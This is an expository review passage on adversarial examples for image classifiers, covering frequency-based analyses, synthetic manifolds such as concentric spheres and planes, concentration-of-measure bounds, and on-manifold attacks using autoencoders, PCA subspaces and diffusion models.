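One can find which part of a perturbation causes an error by deleting the rest and classifying the image again, as with the two toy classifiers in the plane. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered perturbations by frequency to do this. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part reduced accuracy more than the low-frequency part at the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part reduced it more.

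Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, first filtered whole adversarial images. As they let more high frequencies through, the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. This result is ambiguous because the filter also removes detail that the network needs to classify the original photograph. To separate the two effects, they combined the low frequencies of the adversarial image with the high frequencies of the natural one. As they took more of the frequencies from the adversarial image, accuracy fell gradually from its normal level to its level under attack, which shows that the errors did not depend on a single narrow band.

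Chen and colleagues also conclude that low and middle frequencies matter more for vision transformers, a newer type of network, while middle and high frequencies matter more for convolutional networks. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, so the difference between architectures may depend on the dataset or the training method.

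High frequencies have little variance, but networks can use them to classify natural images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed. The networks reached over 50% accuracy, although the remaining features were almost invisible to people. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all but the lowest frequencies from CIFAR-10 test images, which reduced a standard network's accuracy from 94.9% to 18.6%. So at least some of the low-variance directions that attackers exploit contain real information about the label.

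Changing the data also changes the vulnerable directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in separate frequency bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were fairly even across the bands. To find out whether the data or the architecture determined this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies, which now held the original low-frequency content.

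On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was closest along low frequencies, where images vary most, and much further away along high frequencies, where they vary little. These margins seem to conflict with the usual off-manifold account. The comparison covers only some frequency bands, and the smallest perturbation in the full space can combine many of them, but low variance alone does not make a direction vulnerable.

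A final experiment, by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, bears on the theory of unchanged weights. They removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 cosine coefficients. Across three colour channels, this confined the training data to a subspace of 768 dimensions, with 2,304 dimensions orthogonal to it. By Melamed and colleagues' theorem, a two-layer network with standard starting weights would keep a large random gradient in those orthogonal directions. The convolutional network instead developed large margins at the missing frequencies. The same happened when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and briefly trained it further on the filtered ones.

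In a fully connected network, plain gradient descent would have left the first layer's response to the missing frequencies unchanged. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and each filter responds to a broad range of frequencies, so training on low frequencies also changes the response to high ones. This may be why the theory's sharp division between trained and untrained directions does not appear in the networks used for photographs.

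## Spheres, circles and planes as test data

Nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold of photographs, so any measurement of what lies on or off it depends on an approximation. Synthetic data avoid this problem. If all data points lie on a sphere, for example, a formula gives the manifold and the directions off it, and the experimenter can choose the manifold's dimension and codimension. Two studies from 2018 used such data and reached apparently opposite conclusions. One found adversarial examples on the manifold, while the other found that networks become more vulnerable as the number of directions off the manifold grows.

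### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in a space of n = 500 dimensions. Each sphere's surface has k = 499 dimensions, so the codimension is 1. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million different points. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere.

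They then attacked the network without leaving the manifold. The attack moves a point by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales it to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere. It repeats this up to 1,000 times. The correct label cannot change, because it depends only on the length. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

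Leaving the manifold therefore cannot cause these errors. But the result does not show that directions along the sphere are more dangerous than the one leading off it. A step of 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere reaches the midpoint between the two classes, where even the most robust classifier has to change its label, while the errors on the sphere are slightly more than 0.15 away.

A simpler network shows how errors can be both extremely rare and close to most points. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z, the boundary is

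α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

and the network is perfect only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the individual mistakes cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards the axes with the largest coefficients, where they no longer do. With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

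Robust classifiers exist for this problem, since one can check whether a point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another, which uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, or 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. The paper argues that this method gives a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

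### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier with even a small error rate must have errors close to most points. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Their proof has three steps:

1. Among all error regions of size μ, the one furthest from the average point is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This is a known theorem of geometry.
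2. On a sphere of radius 1, any single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with variance 1/n. A cap of size μ therefore starts at a height of about α/√n, where α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.
3. Most points have a coordinate near zero in the direction of the cap, so their distance to it is also about α/√n.

No classifier with error rate μ can do much better than this distance, whatever its architecture. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, α is 2.33 and the distance is 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate below two in a million. At one error in ten million, the limit is 0.23, which is compatible with the measured 0.18.

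Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training-set sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. For this dataset, then, the only way to make a network substantially more robust is to reduce its error rate.

### What PCA finds on these manifolds

PCA cannot find the direction that leads off a sphere. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions sum to r², and by symmetry each has the same average, r²/n. Different coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is r²/n times the identity matrix. All 500 eigenvalues are equal, as both were in the Ferris wheel example. Keeping 95% of the variance means keeping 475 arbitrary components, and the 25 discarded are no more off-manifold than the rest. The normal direction at a point is the line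 from the centre through that point, so it changes from point to point and averages out in the covariance matrix.

Local PCA does not help either. Two points 1.25 apart on a sphere of radius 1 are 77° apart as measured from the sphere's centre. If the closest pair among 10,000 points is that far apart, any neighbourhood of a data point large enough for local PCA extends at least 77° from that point, and a sphere is far from flat over such an angle.

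In their own experiments, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used manifolds that suit PCA better. Their first dataset is two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. The second is two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, which they call planes. They increased the codimension by adding coordinates that are zero for every point, so PCA correctly finds no variance in them.

Even so, PCA can miss the direction that matters for the label. On the planes, each of the two coordinates along the squares has a variance of about 33, while the coordinate that separates the classes has a variance of 1. The first two components explain 98.5% of the variance but contain no information about the label. With only these two components, moving a point straight from one class to the other would count as entirely off-manifold, although the point ends on real data.

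### Covering a tube with balls

In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's explanation, a robust classifier has to correctly label every point in the tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training makes a classifier correct, at best, in a ball of radius ε around each training point. These balls can cover the manifold and still miss almost all of the tube.

The reason is that a ball becomes narrow away from its centre. At a distance t along the manifold from a training point, the ball reaches only √(ε² − t²) in the normal directions, instead of ε. The share of the tube's cross-section that it covers there is

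(1 − t²/ε²)^((n−k)/2)

A ball of radius ε around a training point covers 87% of the tube's cross-section at distance ε/2 from that point if the codimension is 1, but less than a millionth of it if the codimension is 98. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derived an upper limit on the share of the whole tube that N balls can cover. For a two-dimensional manifold of area A in n-dimensional space, the limit simplifies to 2πε²N/(nA). Their planes have a total area of 800, which balls of radius 1 around 450 training points can cover completely. In 100 dimensions, those balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube.

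Training gives no guarantee in the volume outside the balls, but a network may still classify points there correctly. For example, a flat boundary halfway between the planes would be correct in the entire tube, and a network could learn it from very few points. The argument therefore shows that adversarial training allows errors in high codimension, but only an experiment can determine whether networks make them.

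A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, needs fewer examples. If a perturbed point is ε above one plane and the nearest training point is δ away along the plane, the distance between them is √(ε² + δ²). Any point on the other plane is at least 2 − ε away, so the nearest-neighbour label is correct if δ is at most 2√(1 − ε). A classifier guaranteed to be correct only within distance 1 of each training point needs δ to be at most √(1 − ε²). Since the number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional plane grows like 1/δᵏ, the second classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points. The value of 2^(k/2) is 2 for k = 2 and about 1,000 for k = 20.

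### The measured effect of codimension

The experiments were consistent with the argument. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle, retraining 20 times for each codimension. Average robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, under both one-step and iterative attacks. On the planes, they trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the size needed to succeed shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450.

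The result on the circles may have another explanation. The circles lie in a flat two-dimensional subspace, so by Melamed and colleagues' argument, ordinary training never changes the first-layer weights for the added coordinates. These weights keep their random starting values, and adding more coordinates gives an attacker more of them to use. Repeating the experiment with smaller starting weights would help separate this effect from poor coverage of the tube. The explanation does not apply directly to the planes, because adversarial training also shifts the training points along the added coordinates, which gives those weights a gradient.

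Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between one-step perturbations and the normal directions of the circles. They present the small angles as evidence that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold. The last column of this table adds the share expected for random directions:

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
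|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimension 500, the adversarial perturbations are less closely aligned with the normal directions than noise would be. The alignment is far above chance in codimension 1, but there the only normal direction points towards or away from the other circle, and even a perfectly robust classifier would have its gradient in that direction. The fall in robustness is stronger evidence for the off-manifold account than the alignment is.

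### Intrinsic dimension, codimension and curvature

The two studies found different weaknesses because they varied different things. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues as under-sampled, and the sample size supports this description. The network was trained on 50 million points, but it would take more than 10³¹ to place one within distance 1 of every point on the inner sphere. On a manifold with so many dimensions, a network can be wrong in places that random tests never reach. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. The circles and planes have only one or two intrinsic dimensions and are densely sampled, so a network can classify the manifold perfectly and still be wrong just outside it.

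Neither weakness requires curvature. The planes are flat, and robustness on them fell as codimension increased, as it did on the circles. The sphere theorem relies on the data having a small spread in every direction, which is also true of a flat, normally distributed cloud with many equal variances. Gilmer and colleagues consider a similar theorem plausible for such clouds.

Curvature makes a robust boundary harder to represent. A ReLU network, whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input, has a boundary made of flat pieces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated that three straight segments are enough to separate circles of radii 1 and 3, but that withstanding perturbations of 0.9 takes eight. By the same reasoning, the spheres in 500 dimensions require more than 10⁴¹ flat pieces just to separate them without error. This does not rule out a perfect boundary, since a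 single layer of 1,000 units can in principle divide the space into about 10³⁰⁰ regions. The network with squared units needs only one curved surface.

Photographs may have both weaknesses. The training images of CIFAR-10 cannot densely cover a manifold of even 20 dimensions, and thousands of directions lead off it. To test whether errors on the manifold also occur for images, researchers have to search a learned approximation of the manifold, because no formula describes the real one.

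### Why images are unlike a uniform sphere

PCA gives one reason to doubt that the sphere theorem applies to images. For normally distributed data with variance λ along some direction, a flat cut that separates off 1% of the points is about 2.33√λ from the average point. On the sphere, λ is the same in every direction, so all such cuts are equally close. Gilmer and colleagues report that the first 100 components dominate the variance of MNIST, so the direction of the cut matters a great deal. They compared two hypothetical error regions with those of real networks:

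| Error region on MNIST | Error rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cut along the top principal component | 1% | 6.59 |
| Cut along a low-variance component | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The first row rules out any theorem that derives a distance below 6.59 from a 1% error rate alone. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, yet its nearest errors are nearly four times as far away. The true distances may be smaller, since attacks don't always find the nearest error. Robustness on digits, unlike on spheres, can therefore improve without a lower error rate. The second row shows an extreme version of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, with an error region that contains almost no data but is very close to nearly all of it.

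Later theorems extended the sphere argument to other distributions. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to have almost all their probability close to any set that contains half of it. *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys these proofs, along with attempts to measure concentration on real datasets. One of the broadest results, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and any classifier that assigns a class less than half of the possible images. If the class has a probability density of at most U, then with probability at least

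1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

an image from it is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a change of label. For a class spread evenly over all pixel arrays, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. Even a perfect classifier cannot escape this.

The theorem's weakness is its dependence on U. Natural images fill a tiny part of the space, so their density there must be enormous. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robust classification is possible only for data concentrated in this way. If a classifier withstands perturbations of size ε on most images, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks at least as fast as e^(−nε). This is because the robust images are those at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to their class, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's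 volume is close to its edge. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions loses all but 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that are small in volume and well separated. Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. In their example on the sphere, one class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a pole, with a density that rises steeply towards the pole, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates them. Perturbations of 0.01 can move only the tenth of the first class nearest the cut to the other side, and practically none of the second, since most of a high-dimensional sphere is near the equator. Concentration of measure on a sphere therefore makes classifiers vulnerable only if the data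 are spread out over it.

### Image resolution and the volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether image classes have such small volumes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and synthetic images labelled by the AI model that generated them (ResynthDB). For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its images and has sides along the principal components, and divided the negative logarithm of the box's volume by n. On VegSeed, this number rose from 0.80 for 32 × 32 pixel images to 2.91 for 96 × 96, which means that the typical side of the box fell from 45% to 5% of a pixel's range. The other two datasets followed the same pattern.

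Part of this rise may be an artefact. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed more images than dimensions, so they expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. At 96 × 96 pixels, n is 27,648, so there are barely more images than dimensions. PCA then finds directions in which the sample varies much less than the class does, which makes the box too thin. This bias is much smaller at 32 × 32 pixels, where n is 3,072.

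The lowest resolution is enough to make Shafahi and colleagues' theorem uninformative. A value of 0.80 means that U is at least e^(0.80 × 3,072), so the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 28, twice the typical distance of a CIFAR-10 image from the mean image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

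Yet higher resolution made networks more vulnerable by one measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks with different architectures, defences and resolutions, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB, even for the most robust network at each resolution.

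In the L2 norm, the trend is the opposite for these networks. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the total length of the perturbation increased:

| Dataset | L2 norm at 64 × 64 | L2 norm at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The images become about 6.25 times longer, so the perturbations shrink relative to the image but grow in absolute terms. Under the sphere theorem, the perturbations' absolute length would stay constant at a fixed error rate. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, it grew in proportion to the image's side length. The most robust networks fall between these two cases. Some undefended networks did worse than the sphere. On ResynthDB, the L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

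Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the architecture causes the increase in vulnerability relative to image size. Haldar and colleagues had predicted that resolution without useful detail makes networks more vulnerable, because it raises the codimension. But the larger photographs also contain detail that the smaller ones lack, and a network may learn to rely on it. Enlarging the 64 × 64 images to 400 × 400 without adding detail, then training new networks on them, would show how much of the effect comes from the number of pixels alone.

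## Attacks confined to a learned manifold

An attack that can only change one natural image into another stays on the data manifold. If it still fools a classifier, leaving the manifold is not the only cause of adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues found such on-manifold errors when the data manifold was a sphere. For images, researchers usually search an approximation of the manifold, given by either a generative model or the flat subspace spanned by the top principal components.

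### Letters with a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided approximating the manifold for one dataset by building it themselves. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it on 28 × 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so k = 6 and n = 784. The program is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how each number affects the classifier's loss.

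They also used three real datasets: EMNIST (handwritten characters in the format of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier labels male or female). For these, they approximated the manifold of each class with a VAE-GAN, which adds a third network to the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. The third network is trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones, and the decoder is trained to produce images that it classifies as real, which makes them more realistic. The autoencoder's latent code z has 10 numbers.

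The attack looks for the change ζ to the latent code that does the most damage:

maximise J(dec(z + ζ)) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

where dec is the decoder and J is the classifier's loss on the correct label. Every candidate is an output of the decoder, so the search never leaves the learned manifold.

Moving far enough along the manifold changes what the image shows, so a classifier that then changes its answer is not making a mistake. Stutz and colleagues therefore require the original label to remain the most probable under the true data distribution. They tried to ensure this by training a separate model for each class. When they trained one model for all EMNIST classes, some digits turned into other digits even at a limit of 0.1.

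### Distance from the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the same classifiers with ordinary attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 and stopped when the label changed. For each adversarial letter in FONTS, they searched the six parameters for the closest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace spanned by the differences between the image and 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result. The examples from the latent attack were clearly closer to this subspace.

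They conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle. Random noise does too. With k = 6 and n = 784, an expected 0.8% of the noise's squared length lies along the manifold, so its distance from the manifold is 99.6% of its length, or about 97% for the 50-dimensional subspace. The measurements confirm that ordinary perturbations are mostly off-manifold, but without a comparison with noise, they do not show that these perturbations are further off-manifold than chance predicts.

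Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image, the gradient of the loss there must be normal to the manifold. This constrains the gradient's direction but not its length. A classifier whose loss is constant in every direction near the image meets the condition, yet it has no adversarial examples nearby. The assumption also fails near any image for which the latent attack succeeds.

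### On-manifold errors and test accuracy

Stutz and colleagues tested how on-manifold errors relate to ordinary test errors by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As test error fell, the latent attack succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, meaning images that the data distribution could have produced but the classifier gets wrong.

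This is true by definition if the images lie on the manifold. The attack's success rate can still be far above the test error, as it was on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, because a test set samples images at random, while an attacker looks for the worst image near each one.

The success rate also depends heavily on how far the attacker may move the latent code. The supplementary material for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* gives results for an L2 limit of 0.3 on the latent change, about a tenth of the length of a typical latent code (√10 ≈ 3.2). Under this limit, attacks succeeded roughly 40% of the time on FONTS, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on EMNIST. Carlini and Wagner's method, which penalises the size of the change but sets no fixed limit, succeeded roughly 50–70% of the time on all three.

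Training on images from the latent attack improved test accuracy. The gain was large on FONTS, especially with few training images. It was smaller on EMNIST and negligible on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. On both real datasets, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain by training on the most damaging shifts, shears, scalings and rotations instead of using a generative model.

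The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed as the training set grew and test error fell, and on-manifold training did not reduce it either. In some networks the rate was already near 100%, which could hide a small improvement. But on CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion. Ordinary adversarial training did help against ordinary attacks, and on FONTS it matched the accuracy of normal training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many images.

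The lack of protection against ordinary attacks supports the off-manifold account better than the distances do. Training on more images from the manifold improved the classifier's behaviour on the manifold but barely changed its response to ordinary attacks. On the uniform sphere, by contrast, a classifier can become much more robust only by reducing its error rate.

### Attacks along the top and bottom components

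Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared flat and learned descriptions of the manifold. For the flat one, which they call Eigen-AE, they computed the principal components of each class and allowed perturbations only along the top ones. If the rows of A are these components, the attack is

maximise J(x + AᵀΔz) subject to ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ε

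Δz has the same L2 norm as the change it makes to the image, so attacks along the top and bottom components with the same ε are equally large in pixel space. Xiao and colleagues motivate the method as a first-order approximation to a curved manifold. That reasoning implies a different tangent space at each image, but they use a single subspace for the whole class.

On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 12% under an attack along the top 500 components, 22% under an attack along the bottom 500, and 5% under an unrestricted attack. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones. But the attack along the bottom 500 still fooled the network on most images, so the network also responded strongly to changes along components with almost no natural variance. The paper does not report an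 attack confined to 500 random directions, which would provide a baseline for the two restricted attacks.

The result agrees with Mouton's measurements, in which perturbations were largest along the middle components (roughly 15 to 660 for CIFAR-10). The top 500 components include most of these and the bottom 500 include none, so the advantage of the "on-manifold" attack may come from components that a stricter choice of k would have classified as off-manifold.

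The evidence for adversarially trained networks is less reliable. Xiao and colleagues give accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks along 1,000 components, but in the text they assign the lower figure to the bottom components, which contradicts their conclusion. Both figures are also below the 73.22% they report for an unrestricted L2 attack. An unrestricted attacker can use every perturbation available to a restricted one, so with equal limits on perturbation size and a perfect search, the unrestricted attack would reduce accuracy at least as much. Either the size limits differed or the unrestricted search missed many adversarial examples.

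### Attacks on the latent code

Xiao and colleagues' second method, Gen-AE, resembles the latent attack on EMNIST. It encodes an image, changes the code within a limit, and decodes the result with a generator that also takes the class as input. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used variational autoencoders, and for ImageNet they used StyleGAN, a more powerful image generator. The table gives accuracy under repeated gradient attacks on pixels and on latent codes.

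| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
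| ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | On latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Against normally trained networks, the table shows no consistent advantage for on-manifold attacks. The latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (on CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to 0.3%, compared with 7.3% for the pixel attack), but weaker on MNIST and about equal on ImageNet. Unsurprisingly, it was much stronger than the pixel attack against networks trained to resist pixel attacks.

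The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable. The pixel limits were 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, while the latent limits were 1, 0.1 and 0.02, respectively. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits based on the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that a latent attack can change the pixels a lot.

How much it changes them depends on the generator's derivatives, which *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) collects in a matrix, here called Jac. For a small change ζ,

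G(z + ζ) ≈ G(z) + Jac · ζ

so the attack is approximately a step in a local linear approximation of the learned manifold, with a pixel length of ‖Jac · ζ‖₂. The same latent limit allows a long step where the generator stretches its codes and a short one where it compresses them. To make the sizes equal, one could limit the step in pixels instead, which is how later work on the dimpled manifold model used the tangent spaces of autoencoders.

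With a linear generator, one latent unit corresponds to about one standard deviation of the data along each component, so a latent step of a given size changes the image most along the top components. If the first component of CIFAR-10 has a variance of 48, as in an earlier example, a latent step of 0.1 along it changes the image by 0.1 × √48 = 0.7, more than the common L2 limit of 0.5. Along a component with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same step changes the image by only 0.005. Xiao and colleagues found that their latent attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 moved images mainly along the top components, as expected from this scaling even if the classifier is not especially sensitive to them. PCA whitening has the opposite bias, toward low-variance components.

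The table is still evidence that pixel attacks and latent attacks exploit different weaknesses, because training on one gave little protection against the other. Training on both gave MNIST networks about 96% accuracy under each attack, while CIFAR-10 networks reached 50% under pixel attacks and 29% under latent ones. Training on latent attacks raised clean accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on CIFAR-10, where the generator was poor. Stutz and colleagues had also found that the benefit depends on how accurately the generator models the data.

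### The Gaussian model

To explain these results, Xiao and colleagues analysed data from two normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix. PCA describes such data exactly, so the analysis covers only flat manifolds. The classifier fits μ and the covariance matrix to the data. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a point is improbable under the fitted distribution for its class.

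Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let L > 0 set the penalty on the perturbation's squared length, so that a larger L means a smaller attack. The most damaging perturbation moves a point along component i by

(xᵢ − μᵢ) / (Lλᵢ − 1)

and raises the average loss by

½ Σᵢ [ (1 + 1/(Lλᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

provided that Lλᵢ > 1 for every component. Suppose that two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, and L = 200. A point at a typical distance from the mean moves by 1/199 = 0.005 along the first component and by 0.1 along the second. The first movement adds 0.005 to the loss and the second adds 1.5. An attacker who can only use the first component, but may move the point by 0.1 along it, adds about 0.1. With the same L2 limit, the low-variance direction is therefore far more damaging, and an unrestricted attacker will use it almost exclusively.

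The latent attack removes this difference by measuring movement in standard deviations. If the data lie exactly in a q-dimensional subspace, every component inside it contributes equally, and the total increase is

(q/2) · [ (1 + 1/(L − 1))² − 1 ]

The damage grows with the number of dimensions, whatever their variances. (Xiao and colleagues state that it is of order q/L², but for large L their exact formula is close to q/L.)

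They also derive how adversarial training changes the fitted covariance matrix. Under ordinary adversarial training, the variance along component i grows by a factor of

½ + 1/(Lλᵢ) + √(1/(Lλᵢ) + ¼)

This factor is 2.6 when Lλᵢ = 1 but only 1.02 when Lλᵢ = 100, so the classifier mainly learns to tolerate changes in low-variance directions. Latent adversarial training enlarges all the variances inside the subspace by the same factor. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed this pattern: adversarial images made with the ordinarily trained network had larger bottom eigenvalues than the original data, while those made with the latently trained network had larger top eigenvalues. This would explain why neither kind of training protects against the attack used in the other.

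The model predicts that an attack along the bottom components does more damage than one of equal L2 size along the top components, but on CIFAR-10 the attack along the top 500 was stronger. The model's loss function may be responsible. A likelihood falls sharply when a point moves in a direction in which the data hardly vary, even if the point gets no closer to another class, but a trained network need not respond to such a move at all. The increase in the model's loss measures how unusual an image has become, so it cannot by itself explain a high rate of wrong labels.

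### When the approximation includes unnatural images

An attack confined to an approximate manifold can succeed by finding either a natural image that the classifier gets wrong or an unnatural image that the approximation wrongly includes. The second cannot happen on FONTS, because its generator defines the data. The on-manifold errors in FONTS are therefore real and do not depend on the quality of a VAE-GAN.

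The other datasets give weaker evidence. On EMNIST, successful latent attacks often make interpretable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. But Stutz and colleagues describe most of their on-manifold faces from CelebA as not very realistic. Such images can fool a classifier because of errors in the generator rather than because natural faces are hard to classify.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder was not good enough on CIFAR-10 and that small changes to its codes produced blurred images. Blurring alone can cause many errors, as Krishnamachari and colleagues found when they removed all but the lowest frequencies. Xiao and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on images that the autoencoder has encoded and decoded with no change to their codes, which is needed to separate the effect of the attack from that of the blur.

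Eigen-AE adds its perturbation to the original photograph, so using the PCA subspace does not blur the image. But the subspace allows steps much larger than the natural variation along some components. The earlier estimates for CIFAR-10 put the average standard deviation of components 217 to 660 at about 0.13, so a perturbation of 0.5 along one of them is nearly four standard deviations. This perturbation counts as on-manifold in Eigen-AE if the component is among the top 500, even though hardly any photographs lie that far from the mean along it.

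### Diffusion models

Better generators reduce the problem but do not remove it. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to attack ImageNet classifiers. The simplest method, classifier guidance, pulls the image towards a chosen wrong class by adding the gradient of the classifier's probability for that class at each denoising step. Collins and colleagues found that this mostly produced ordinary adversarial examples, in which the images with and without guidance looked almost the same and differed only by a small perturbation. So even a search that starts from a strong model of natural images can end up exploiting the small perturbations that the off-manifold account is meant to explain.

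NatADiff averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens fragile perturbations. It also steers the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both the correct and the wrong class, such as "banana and burger", so the images contain visible features of the wrong class. Collins and colleagues tested whether images made to fool one network also fool others. The table shows results for attacks on a ResNet-50. In the two diffusion attacks, each wrong class was chosen for its similarity to the correct one.

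| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Success against eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5% | 3–11% |
| Ordinary pixel attack | 99% | 4–12% |
| Classifier guidance | 99.9% | 30–44% |
| NatADiff | 99% | 45–72% |

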